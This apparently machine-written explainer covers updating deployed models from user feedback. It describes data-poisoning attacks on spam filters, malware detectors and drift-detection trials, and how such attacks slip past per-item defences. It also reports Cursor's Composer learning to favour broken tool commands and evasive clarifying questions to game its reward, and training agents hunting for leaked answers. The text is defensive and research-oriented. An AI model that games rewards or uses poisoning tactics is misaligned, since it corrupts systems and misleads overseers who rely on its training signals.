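# Updating deployed models online when the feedback may be wrong or poisoned

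## Learning from feedback after deployment

Online learning means updating a machine-learning model while people are using it, with the data that its use produces. Most models learn in a training phase and stay fixed after release. Others keep learning after release, as when a spam filter learns from the messages that users mark as junk, a recommender from clicks, or a forecasting model from the outcomes that follow its forecasts. *Feedback* here means any such signal that a deployed model learns from, including labels, clicks, ratings, reactions and outcomes.

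Updating a deployed model on feedback keeps it current as the world changes. It also gives the people who supply the feedback some control over the model, and some of that feedback is wrong. Users click by accident, logging software records their actions incorrectly, and attackers can send false signals. The two main safeguards from research on changing data are to test each update on trusted data before keeping it and to scale each update to the strength of the evidence that the world has changed.

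### The loop in a working product

In the basic loop, a model makes a prediction, the system around it records feedback, and a training procedure uses that feedback to update the model's parameters. The updated model then makes the next prediction.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, ran this loop at large scale. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported over 400 million requests a day and explained how Cursor trained the model on programmers' responses.

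The method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Cursor's real reward was more complicated and also depended on the suggestion's size.

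The update follows from the policy gradient theorem. If π(a|s, θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward, then the average reward rises fastest in the direction given by the average of ∇log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a). A step in that direction makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The average has to be taken over the current model's actions, but after an update the existing records come from the previous model. Cursor therefore had to deploy each new version to users to collect the data for the next step.

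One such cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrived in that time, though many led to no suggestion. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* also rules out training on data from users who turn on Privacy Mode.

Jain reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. These are the company's own figures. If both are relative changes on equal traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

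*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach applied to Composer, a Cursor model that carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor could release an improved Composer as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both accounts of the training loop predate SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in August 2026, after which the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

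### Updating after every item, in batches, or by release

Cursor's loop falls between two extremes. At one extreme, the model changes after every item. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard protocol, called *test-then-train*. The model predicts an answer for an input, the right answer arrives, and the system scores the prediction and learns from the pair before the next input arrives. Research on data streams usually allows only one pass over the data, so the system cannot return to an item later.

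Periodic retraining is the other extreme. Developers collect data for weeks or months, train a new version offline and release it. GitHub has updated the model behind its Copilot edit suggestions this way in several major releases since launch.

How often a model is updated affects its safety as well as its freshness. A model that learns from every item can adapt to a change within a few items, but a false item also takes effect before anyone can inspect it. Periodic retraining leaves weeks for inspection, but the deployed model grows stale in the meantime. Training on a few hours of feedback at a time, as Cursor does, leaves a pause in which each update can be tested before it is deployed.

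### Natural drift

*Natural drift*, which researchers call concept drift, is an unplanned change over time in the data or in the right answers. Cossu and colleagues describe the data with a joint probability distribution P(X, y) over inputs X and right answers y, and sort drift by which part of that distribution changes.

Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, when programmers take up a new language, the model receives requests of a kind it has rarely or never seen, but the right completion for every older request stays the same. Cossu and colleagues call this *virtual drift*. It can hurt a model even when the inputs are not strictly new. If traffic shifts toward inputs that were rare in the earlier data, the model may have learned to handle them only roughly.

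In *real drift*, the right answers change for inputs the model has already learned to handle. For example, when a software library renames a function, a completion that was correct last month becomes an error. The model then has to unlearn the old answer, whereas after virtual drift it should keep what it learned and add to it. Real drift is harder than virtual drift to distinguish from false feedback, because real drift and false feedback can both contradict earlier feedback on the same inputs.

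Drift also differs in its timing. Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, describes four patterns, according to how the process that generates the data changes its true parameters:

- Sudden drift: the parameters have one value before some moment τ and another from τ onwards.
- Incremental drift: the parameters move by a small amount at each step, so that today's value is yesterday's plus an increment.
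- Gradual drift: each item comes from either the old state or the new one, and the probability of the new one climbs from 0 to 1.
- Recurring drift: an earlier state returns, as a seasonal pattern does.

In everyday usage and much of the literature, "gradual" covers both the second and the third. Read adds that an outlier, a single odd value, is not drift. Drift shows up over time, because after a shift a model that has not adapted makes one error after another. Most change detectors look for such a run. They are statistical tests that raise an alarm when recent errors or data differ from earlier ones.

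### Label noise and poisoning

Test-then-train assumes that the true answer arrives after each prediction, which Read also lists among the field's usual assumptions. Deployed systems rarely meet this assumption. For example, when a programmer presses Tab to accept a code suggestion, the keypress shows that they accepted it but doesn't show that the code was correct.

A missing key press is even worse evidence. The open-source project RLinf built an imitation of Cursor's loop, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. Its editor plug-in reports a rejection whenever the user makes other edits or lets 10 seconds pass without pressing Tab. Training therefore treats a programmer who stops to answer the phone as having rejected the suggestion. This is *label noise*, meaning wrong feedback that nobody gave deliberately to steer the model.

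Such noise would not average out under Cursor's simplified reward. If one in five would-be acceptances were logged as rejections, a suggestion would need a true acceptance chance of 31% to earn a positive reward on average, and the model would learn to stay silent too often. If instead one record in ten were flipped at random in either direction, the threshold would fall to 19% and the model would interrupt too often. More data would not help in either case, because the average would converge to the wrong value.

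*Poisoning* is feedback or data that somebody plants to change what a model learns. Individual poisoned records may look the same as label noise, but an attacker chooses them for their effect and can concentrate them. For example, if honest programmers accept a suggestion 10% of the time, the simplified reward discourages showing it. Accounts that always accept the suggestion need to supply only a sixth of the feedback on it to raise the recorded rate to 25%, the threshold above which the reward favors showing it. Almost no one could supply a sixth of all Cursor's traffic, but a handful of accounts might be enough to supply a sixth of the feedback on one rare kind of suggestion.

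Some of the bad feedback in Composer's training fits neither description, because it came from the model's own behaviour and no outsider had planted it. Cursor had at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then favoured broken commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which the reward function could have penalised. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward function.

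### The step size

The *step size*, or learning rate, is the factor that sets how far one piece of feedback moves the model's parameters. Its effects are easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, an estimate θ that follows a mean. Whenever a value y arrives, the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards it:

θ ← θ + η(y − θ)

The update θ ← θ + η(y − θ) is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, applied to the squared error ½(y − θ)². It makes θ a weighted average of past values, in which a value k steps old has weight η(1 − η)^k. About two thirds of the weight falls on the last ten values at η = 0.1 and on the last hundred at η = 0.01.

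Read argued that gradient steps are well suited to drifting data because they move the existing parameters towards the new state, whereas the popular decision-tree methods detect a change and rebuild part of the model from scratch. How well gradient steps do this depends on the step size η, because raising it reduces one error but increases another.

The estimate lags when the true mean moves. If the mean rises by δ at every step, the estimate falls behind until one correction, η times the gap, equals one rise of the mean, so the gap settles at about δ/η. The estimate is also noisy, even when the mean is fixed. If the values scatter around a fixed mean with variance σ², each step multiplies the estimate's existing variance by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ², so the variance settles at ησ²/(2 − η).

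If σ = 1 and the mean rises by 0.01 a step, then at η = 0.1 the lag is 0.1 and the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23. At η = 0.01 the noise falls to 0.07, but the lag grows to 1. The sum of squared lag and variance is smallest at η ≈ 0.07, or at about 0.3 if the mean moves ten times as fast. No fixed step size suits both slow and fast change. This is the argument for a *change-aware step size*, which rises when evidence of change appears and falls back as that evidence fades.

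Suppose an attacker plants five values in a row, each 20 units above the true mean, and there is no ordinary noise. At η = 0.1 they move θ by 20 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 8.2 units, and at η = 0.01 by 20 × (1 − 0.99⁵) = 0.98. The smaller step keeps the peak error low, but the error also shrinks more slowly after the burst. The larger step brings the error from 8.2 to under 1 within 20 updates, while the smaller one needs 69 updates just to halve its 0.98. Summed over all updates from the first planted value onwards, the error totals 100 units for both step sizes.

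A smaller step size slows the bias from a lasting attack but does not remove it. If 5% of all values are permanently 20 units too high, the average incoming value is 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit too high, and θ settles 1 unit too high at either step size. It covers nine tenths of that distance in about 22 updates at η = 0.1 and about 230 at η = 0.01, so the smaller step leaves more time in which somebody may notice the attack.

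### Clipping

*Clipping* limits how much any single piece of feedback can influence an update. In the example, suppose the update replaces any error y − θ above 3 with 3, and any error below −3 with −3. If the noise in honest feedback has standard deviation 1, clipping rarely changes the error from an honest value while the estimate is near the mean.

At η = 0.1, each planted value can now move θ by at most 0.3, and the burst of five moves it by 1.5 instead of 8.2. The lasting bias b also shrinks, settling at b ≈ 0.16, where the pull of the honest 95% cancels the capped push of the planted 5% (0.95b = 0.05 × 3).

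Clipping also slows the estimate's response to real changes. If the true mean rises by 20 units at once, all genuine feedback values are far from the estimate, and the cap reduces the effect of each one. At η = 0.1, the unclipped estimate comes within 3 units of the new mean after 19 updates, while the clipped estimate takes 57.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1, clipped at 3 | η = 0.01, clipped at 3 |
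|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after five planted values, 20 units too high | 8.2 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Lasting bias if 5% of values stay planted | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Updates to come within 3 units after a genuine jump of 20 | 19 | 189 | 57 | 567 |

The last column shows the most cautious setting, which is the safest against both attacks but nearly useless for a model that has to adapt to sudden changes.

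Clipping also depends on most of the feedback being honest. When planted values make up 60% of the stream, the unclipped estimate ends 12 units too high and the clipped one 18, because the cap now limits how far the honest minority can move the estimate back towards the true mean. An attacker who knows the cap can also adapt by planting values a little over 3 units too high, which move the estimate about as far as values 20 units too high and look far less unusual.

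### Testing an update and undoing it

Step sizes and caps limit how far feedback can move a model, but they do not determine whether the change improved it. That requires evidence from another source. A *trusted set* is a collection of examples whose labels do not come from the feedback being judged. A *validation gate* keeps a proposed update only if the updated model passes a test on a trusted set. *Rollback* restores an earlier saved version of the model when damage is discovered after an update has gone live.

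In Composer's loop, Cursor ran each updated model on its test suites and deployed it only if they showed no significant regression. One of these suites, CursorBench, comes close to a trusted set in the strict sense. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes it as a set of private engineering tasks, mostly from Cursor's own codebase, that the company holds out of training. User feedback, such as pressing Tab or sending angry messages, does not affect which answers count as correct on CursorBench.

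Keeping such a set trustworthy takes work. Robinson reported that, during training, agents searched the version history of a code repository for finished solutions and the internet for copies of public tests with the answers exposed. Cursor responded by removing the history before each run and restricting which sites the agents could reach. Some of the stored answers also become outdated after real drift, and a gate that relies on them can reject an update that the model needs.

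## Testing each message before a spam filter learns from it

Cursor tests a whole updated model before deploying it. A finer-grained safeguard is to test each piece of feedback separately and leave out any piece that makes the model worse. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that outsiders could ruin SpamBayes, an email filter with over 700,000 downloads, just by sending it mail. The paper then tried this safeguard on the filter.

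### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes labels each message as spam, legitimate or unsure. It splits the text into tokens, which are mostly words, and learns a spam score for each word from messages that already have labels. Suppose the training mail contains N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and the word w occurs in N_S(w) and N_H(w) of them. The raw score of w is

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

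A word that is equally common in spam and in legitimate mail scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in spam scores 1. Since a word seen once or twice is weak evidence, SpamBayes pulls the raw score towards a default value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets how strongly the default counts.

To classify a new message, the filter uses up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical evidence. For n words with scores f(w), let H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w)), where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and let S be the same quantity with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate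 if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. A message with ten words at 0.95 and ten at 0.05 scores exactly 0.5 because the evidence on the two sides cancels.

### Why retraining gives outsiders influence

The words used in spam and legitimate mail change over time, so Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. Anyone who can send the organisation an email can then add to its training data. The researchers let the attacker write the body of a message but not its headers, and assumed that every planted message would be labelled as spam in the training data.

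Checking labels won't easily stop this attack, because the spam label is correct. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, pointed out that planted messages are unsolicited mail from strangers, so even a careful user will mark them as spam. The harm comes from the ordinary words in them, which the filter learns to treat as signs of spam.

An attacker can shift the scores of rare words most easily. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages and, for simplicity, x = 0.5 and s = 1. A product name that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam scores 0.08. After 100 planted messages that contain the name, about 1% of the training mail, it scores 0.95. If the planted messages also contain a common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Nelson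 noted, however, that a rare word is less likely to appear in the mail that the attacker wants to block.

### An untargeted and a targeted attack

The untargeted version, called a dictionary attack, uses messages with a huge vocabulary, so that almost any legitimate message shares words with them. The attacker wants to make the filter so unreliable that people turn it off and see all the spam. Nelson and colleagues added 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, so the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail. When the messages drew on a list of 90,000 words common in online newsgroups, the filter misfiled 36% of legitimate mail.

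The attacker supplied a much larger share of the text than of the messages, which was 1%. When planted messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. Limiting how many words each message can contribute, a form of clipping, would remove much of the attacker's influence. However, Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adjust their messages to get around size limits.

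In a *focused attack*, the attacker tries to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by planting mail that contains words the message will probably use. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages with a mailbox of 5,000. They planted 300 messages, which is 6% of 5,000, although the paper gives the figure as 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. With 100 planted messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

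### Reject On Negative Impact

The researchers' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures what a candidate message does to the filter before letting it into the training data:

1. Draw a training sample of 20 messages and a validation sample of 50 from mail that already has labels.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and compare their errors.
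4. Repeat this with new samples until there are five comparisons, and average the change in errors.
5. Discard the candidate if it makes the filter significantly worse.

The small training sample makes the effect of one message visible. One message added to 10,000 would barely change any score, but one added to 20 makes up about 5% of the sample. Many words in the validation mail do not appear in those 20 messages, so they have the default score of 0.5 and the filter ignores them. If the candidate message is labeled spam and contains one of these words, the word's score rises to 0.75 (again with x = 0.5 and s = 1), and the filter starts to count it as evidence of spam. A dictionary message raises the scores of tens of thousands of words in this way.

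Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Each validation sample held about 25 legitimate messages. Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of these that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those values rejected every attack message and none of the ordinary spam. The researchers called these experiments preliminary. They tested no legitimate messages as candidates for training, and a threshold that wrongly rejects about 2% of ordinary spam could still reject none in 120 trials.

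On the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008, Justin Mason suggested that the scheme might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages. They increased the training and validation samples to 100 messages each. To set the rejection threshold from the data, they measured how much each of 50 messages from the existing mailbox changed the filter's accuracy. They then rejected any candidate whose effect fell more than three standard deviations below the median.

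With no attack under way, the test wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam. Without those messages in its training data, the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell only from 97% to 95%, and its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suspected that training on some ordinary messages hurts the filter more than it helps.

The test again caught every dictionary message. It caught only 7% of focused messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The table shows how planted messages affected the filter when they made up 1% of the training mail.

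| Attack | Messages measured | Classified correctly without the test | Classified correctly with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All legitimate mail | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English word list | All legitimate mail | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, newsgroup words | All legitimate mail | 47% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words known | Target messages | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% of words known | Target messages | 5.8% | 19% |
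| Focused, 100% of words known | Target messages | 0% | 21% |

The test did well against the dictionary attack because a message that makes the filter worse on nearly all mail also makes it worse on the validation sample. A focused message affects mail that resembles one future email, and the validation sample may contain nothing like that email. Detection improved as the attacker learned more of the target's words, probably because a longer word list overlaps with more ordinary mail. More validation mail would help only if some of it resembled the target, and the defender does not know which message the attacker has chosen.

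### The cost of testing every message

To test each candidate message, the defender has to update several small filters and run each one on 100 validation messages. Barreno and colleagues reported three filters when describing the experiment but five when discussing the computation required, so testing one candidate took either 300 or 500 classifications. In their unoptimised code, the defence made training about a hundred times slower.

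The defence can also reject examples that the filter needs as mail changes over time. A new kind of spam may share many words with legitimate mail, so training on even a correctly labelled example may increase errors on the older validation messages. Barreno and colleagues raised this possibility but did not measure how often it happens.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that required less computation. It left the planted mail in the training data but changed the filter's thresholds. They trained the filter on half of the mail and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds for the spam and unsure labels. Under the dictionary attack, the adjusted filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the mail was planted, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

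### Planted items that each look harmless

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted attack that exploits defenses that judge items one at a time. Each planted item looks ordinary, has the label an honest reviewer would give it, and does little harm alone. The attacker in effect runs the defender's test in advance on a substitute model and keeps only the items that pass. Together, these items change the defender's model's answer for one target while leaving its other answers almost unchanged.

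One experiment used a malware detector for Android apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded against half of the targets by planting an average of 77 apps, about 0.1% of the training data. The detector kept 99% of its original F1 score, a measure that reflects both missed malware and false alarms. Correct labelling again offered little protection. The researchers altered 11,847 benign apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and 89% still passed as benign.

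Suciu and colleagues tested Reject On Negative Impact on two of the four systems they attacked, the malware detector and a program that predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit. It fixed none of the wrong answers on either. The malware result covers only 97 successful attacks because the defence did not finish in time on the others. The researchers ran the defence without a clean validation set, which they considered more realistic. The lack of trusted data may explain part of the failure, but a clean set would probably not have changed much, since the attacker had chosen items for their small individual effects. Seventy-seven items can together move the target all the way to the wrong answer even if each moves it only one seventy-seventh of the way and looks harmless on its own.

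The researchers also built a version that measures each item's effect on the target alone. It fixed 15% of the attacks on the malware detector, 20% on a system that predicts data breaches and 40% on the predictor of exploited flaws, where it also reduced the F1 score to 67% of its normal value. To use this version, someone must know which input the model got wrong and what the right answer was. It can therefore help clean up the training data after someone has found the damage, but it cannot screen new data for an unknown target.

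Testing each item takes far more computation with neural networks. Suciu and colleagues did not run either version of the test on their image classifier because they would have had to train more than 50,000 networks for every threshold they tried. Testing a whole update takes only one comparison and measures the combined effect of all its items, but it can still miss a targeted attack if the trusted set contains nothing like the target.

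Since item-by-item tests miss this kind of attack, Suciu and colleagues looked for ways to make it harder for attackers to produce useful items. One is to keep some of a model's features secret. Attackers who knew 20% of the malware detector's features succeeded against 3% of targets, and those who knew 60% succeeded against 12%, compared with 50% for an attacker who knew everything. Another is to rely partly on information that outsiders cannot change. When attackers could alter only the features in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, their success rate fell to 32%. Neither restriction protected the image classifier much. Restricted attackers succeeded against 63% to 78% of targets, compared with 70% for an unrestricted attacker.

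Barreno and colleagues had earlier proposed combining several models with different weaknesses and giving more weight to those with better records. An attacker would then have to plant data that works against the whole group.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Nelson's thesis reproduces real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks because they contain many rare words and no sales pitch. However, the text does not show the senders' purpose, which may have been something else.

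Google's evidence is more direct. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google researcher Bursztein (2018) described advanced groups of spammers who regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how many false reports the spammers sent or whether more spam reached users as a result, so his account is evidence that spammers tried to poison the filter, but not that they succeeded.

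The Gmail attackers gave false labels to let spam through, whereas the attackers in the SpamBayes study relied on correct labels to block legitimate mail. Nelson's thesis also tested what happens when an attacker can get mail into the training data as legitimate. When the attacker controlled less than 10% of the training data, the user saw almost 90% of the spam the attacker had chosen.

Bursztein recommended three precautions. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for example by capping how many reports count from each user. The second is to run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their outputs. The third is to build a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and to launch a new classifier only if it labels that set accurately.

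The golden dataset is a trusted set, and the launch rule is a validation gate for the whole model. Such a gate is well suited to catching mass false reporting, which tends to cause errors across many kinds of spam. It could easily miss an attack like the one on the malware detector, where overall performance barely changed. A cap on each user's contribution can limit both kinds of attack because it works even if nobody detects the damage. However, attackers can get around a cap by using many accounts, and Bursztein described active black markets that sell accounts and internet addresses for this purpose.

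## Confirming a change before replacing the model

The spam-filter defences protect a working model from bad data. After real drift, though, the model is out of date, and training a new one on recent data may work better than correcting it. Change detectors can signal when to do this, but most monitor the model's recorded errors, which also rise when the feedback is wrong. A system that replaces its model at every alarm can therefore discard a good model because of bad feedback.

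### Two standard change detectors

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It tracks the share of wrong predictions, p, since the current model began. After i predictions, the standard deviation of that share is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

While nothing changes, p should fall or hold steady as the model learns, and s shrinks. DDM remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and compares the current values with them:

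- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- Alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

When DDM issues a warning, it starts storing examples. If an alarm follows, it replaces the old model with a new one trained on the stored examples. If the error rate falls back instead, DDM treats the warning as false.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 predictions, and its error rate then jumps to 30%. On average, the warning comes about 50 predictions after the jump and the alarm about 105 after it, so the new model starts with the roughly 55 examples collected in between. If the jump comes after 10,000 predictions instead, the alarm comes about 310 predictions after it, because p averages over all the model's predictions and new errors raise it more slowly when there are many earlier ones.

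Gama and colleagues tested DDM on simulated tasks, including one whose right answers reverse halfway through. On that task, a neural network ended with an error rate of 49% without DDM and 2% with it. The benefit was much smaller for a perceptron, a simple linear model, whose error fell from 12.6% to 11.5%. On census data from a single point in time, where there should be no drift, DDM never raised an alarm.

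ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the dilution by forgetting old results. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a window of recent values, such as a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct prediction. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

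ε = √(½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ))

where n = n₀ + n₁, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. The user chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

With δ = 0.01, ADWIN needs about 195 new values to detect the same jump from 10% to 30%, whether the older part of its window holds 1,000 values or 10,000. Smaller changes take many more new values to detect, such as about 4,500 for a rise from 10% to 15% with 10,000 older values.

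### False alarms and delay

Making either test stricter lengthens the delay. In the example, lowering ADWIN's δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the wait from about 195 values to about 255.

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) tests a detector that lets the user set the average number of observations between false alarms. The system resets its classifier at every alarm. The paper compares accuracy at settings of 100 and 600 on simulated streams in which the right answers reverse once.

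When the reversal came after 50 observations, one classifier was right 65% of the time with the sensitive setting and 61% with the strict one. When it came after 200, the strict setting did slightly better, with 73% against 72%, because the sensitive detector had more time to discard a good classifier before the reversal. The best setting depends on how often such changes occur, which is usually unknown beforehand. Ross and colleagues pointed out that the false-alarm rate also affects how to interpret alarms, since five in 500 observations mean little if the detector raises a false one every 100.

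### DriftSurf's trial period

If a false alarm cost less, a system could afford a more sensitive detector. Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues (2021), in *DriftSurf*, reduced the cost by letting an alarm open a trial between the old model and a new one. Their algorithm processes labelled data in batches and moves between a stable state and a reactive state:

1. In the stable state, one model predicts the answers for each batch and then learns from the labels. DriftSurf also saves frozen copies of it, namely the best-performing version from each of the last two windows of W batches.
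2. DriftSurf runs the better of these two copies on each new batch. If the copy's error exceeds its recorded best by more than a margin d, the reactive state begins.
3. The reactive state lasts up to r batches. A new model starts from random parameters and learns only from these batches, while the old model also keeps learning. The model that did better on the latest batch makes the predictions for the next one.
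4. Halfway through, DriftSurf saves a copy of the new model. It then compares this copy with the frozen copy of the old model on the remaining r/2 batches, which neither copy has trained on.
5. The new model takes over if its copy's error is lower by more than a second margin d′, which was half of d in the experiments. Otherwise the old model stays.

If the frozen copy's error drops back below the alarm level, the trial ends early and the old model stays. Without this rule, a real change during a false trial would leave both models trained on a mixture of old and new data.

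The trial compares the two models on unseen batches, so it acts as a validation gate for the reaction to an apparent change. An earlier version, *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020), compared them on batches they had just learned from, which could favour whichever model fitted those batches more closely.

### Comparison with a learner told when drift occurs

Tahmasbi and colleagues compared DriftSurf with Aware, an ideal learner that is given the time of every drift. At each drift, Aware starts a new model and trains it on the data that arrives afterwards.

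The analysis assumes that a model's error from limited data shrinks with the number of examples n as H(n) = h/n^α, where h is a constant and α lies between ½ and 1. If n examples have arrived since the last drift, Aware's average error on them is at most H(n) above the lowest that any available model could reach. The theorem limits DriftSurf's excess error to 7/4^(1−α) times H(n), which is 3.5 to 7 times Aware's limit. This holds with high probability in the stable state, starting a little more than 3W batches after the drift.

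A larger margin d reduces false alarms but misses more changes, and the proof also bounds both risks. The chance that a batch of m examples opens a needless trial is at most 2·exp(−md²/8). For m = 4,000, this limit is 1.3% at d = 0.1 but 57% at d = 0.05. If a drift raises the frozen copy's error by Δ, the chance that a batch fails to open a trial is at most 2·exp(−m(Δ − d)²/8).

DriftSurf can use the smaller margin because it usually keeps the old model after a trial started by a false alarm. The chance that it replaces the old model in such a trial falls with the square of that model's age. In a long stable period, DriftSurf's model is expected to have trained on more than a quarter of the whole history. If every false alarm reset the model, its average age would stop growing.

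These results require an abrupt change bigger than d, after which the old model stays worse for some time. They also assume that, before and after each drift, some available model makes no errors. Lasting label noise violates this assumption, because if 5% of labels are wrong at random, even a model that is always right will have a recorded error of 5%.

### Results on ten datasets

The experiments comprised 13 tests on five synthetic datasets, two real ones with artificial drift and three other real ones, with some datasets used in several versions. Every method trained a simple classifier, logistic regression. The most informative comparison is with a method that resets the model every time DriftSurf's alarm sounds, because it differs from DriftSurf only in skipping the trial. The table gives error rates for five of the tests and averages over all 13.

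| Test | Reset at every alarm | DriftSurf | Ensemble of ten models | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA, synthetic, 20% noise | 24.9% | 24.3% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| SINE1, synthetic | 18.4% | 18.7% | 21.2% | 17.1% |
| CoverType, artificial drift | 26.7% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 26.7% |
| Electricity, real | 32.0% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| PowerSupply, real | 30.8% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 30.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 22.4% | 21.9% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

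The trial reduced the error by half a percentage point on average and by three points on the electricity data, where false alarms were common. DriftSurf also handled random noise well. On the noisy SEA data, its error was 24.3%, compared with 28.9% for MDDM, a leading detector-based method.

DriftSurf beat Aware on 7 of the 13 tests, although Aware was given the exact time of each drift. Aware always restarts with a new model after a drift, but sometimes the old model is still better, for example when only the inputs changed or when the old model can learn the new answers without losing much of the old ones. Even a perfect drift detector would not solve this problem, because detecting a drift does not show whether a new model would do better.

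The advantage depends on having spare computing power, because DriftSurf trains two models during a trial. When each method had to divide a fixed amount of training among its models, DriftSurf beat the reset method on six tests, lost on six and tied on one, though it still beat the ensemble on all 13.

Letting the new model make predictions before the trial ended also lowered the average error to 22.1%, from 22.9% when it had to wait for the final decision.

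### How planted labels can win the trial

The batches that decide the trial are new to both copies, but they are not a trusted set, because their labels come from the same feedback that raised the alarm. The trial is therefore only as reliable as those labels.

Suppose the old model is a content filter that is wrong 10% of the time, with d = 10 percentage points and d′ = 5 percentage points. An attacker reverses every label on one topic that makes up a quarter of the traffic. The old model now disagrees with 90% of the labels on that topic, so its recorded error rises to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%, and a trial begins.

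The new model learns from the planted labels. Suppose it disagrees with 15% of the labels on every topic because it has had little training. Its recorded error is then 15%, half that of the old model, so it easily passes the comparison. On the attacked topic, however, it agrees with 85% of the planted labels and so gives the wrong answer 85% of the time. Its true error is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 85% = 32.5%.

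Suppose the same number of false labels are scattered at random. The old model's recorded error is again 30%, so a trial begins. But random false labels give the new model no consistent pattern to learn. If it still learns mostly correct answers, with a true error of 15%, its recorded error is 32.5%. That is higher than the old model's, so the old model stays in place.

| | Scattered false labels | Labels reversed on one topic |
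|---|---|---|
| Old model's recorded error | 30% | 30% |
| New model's recorded error | 32.5% | 15% |
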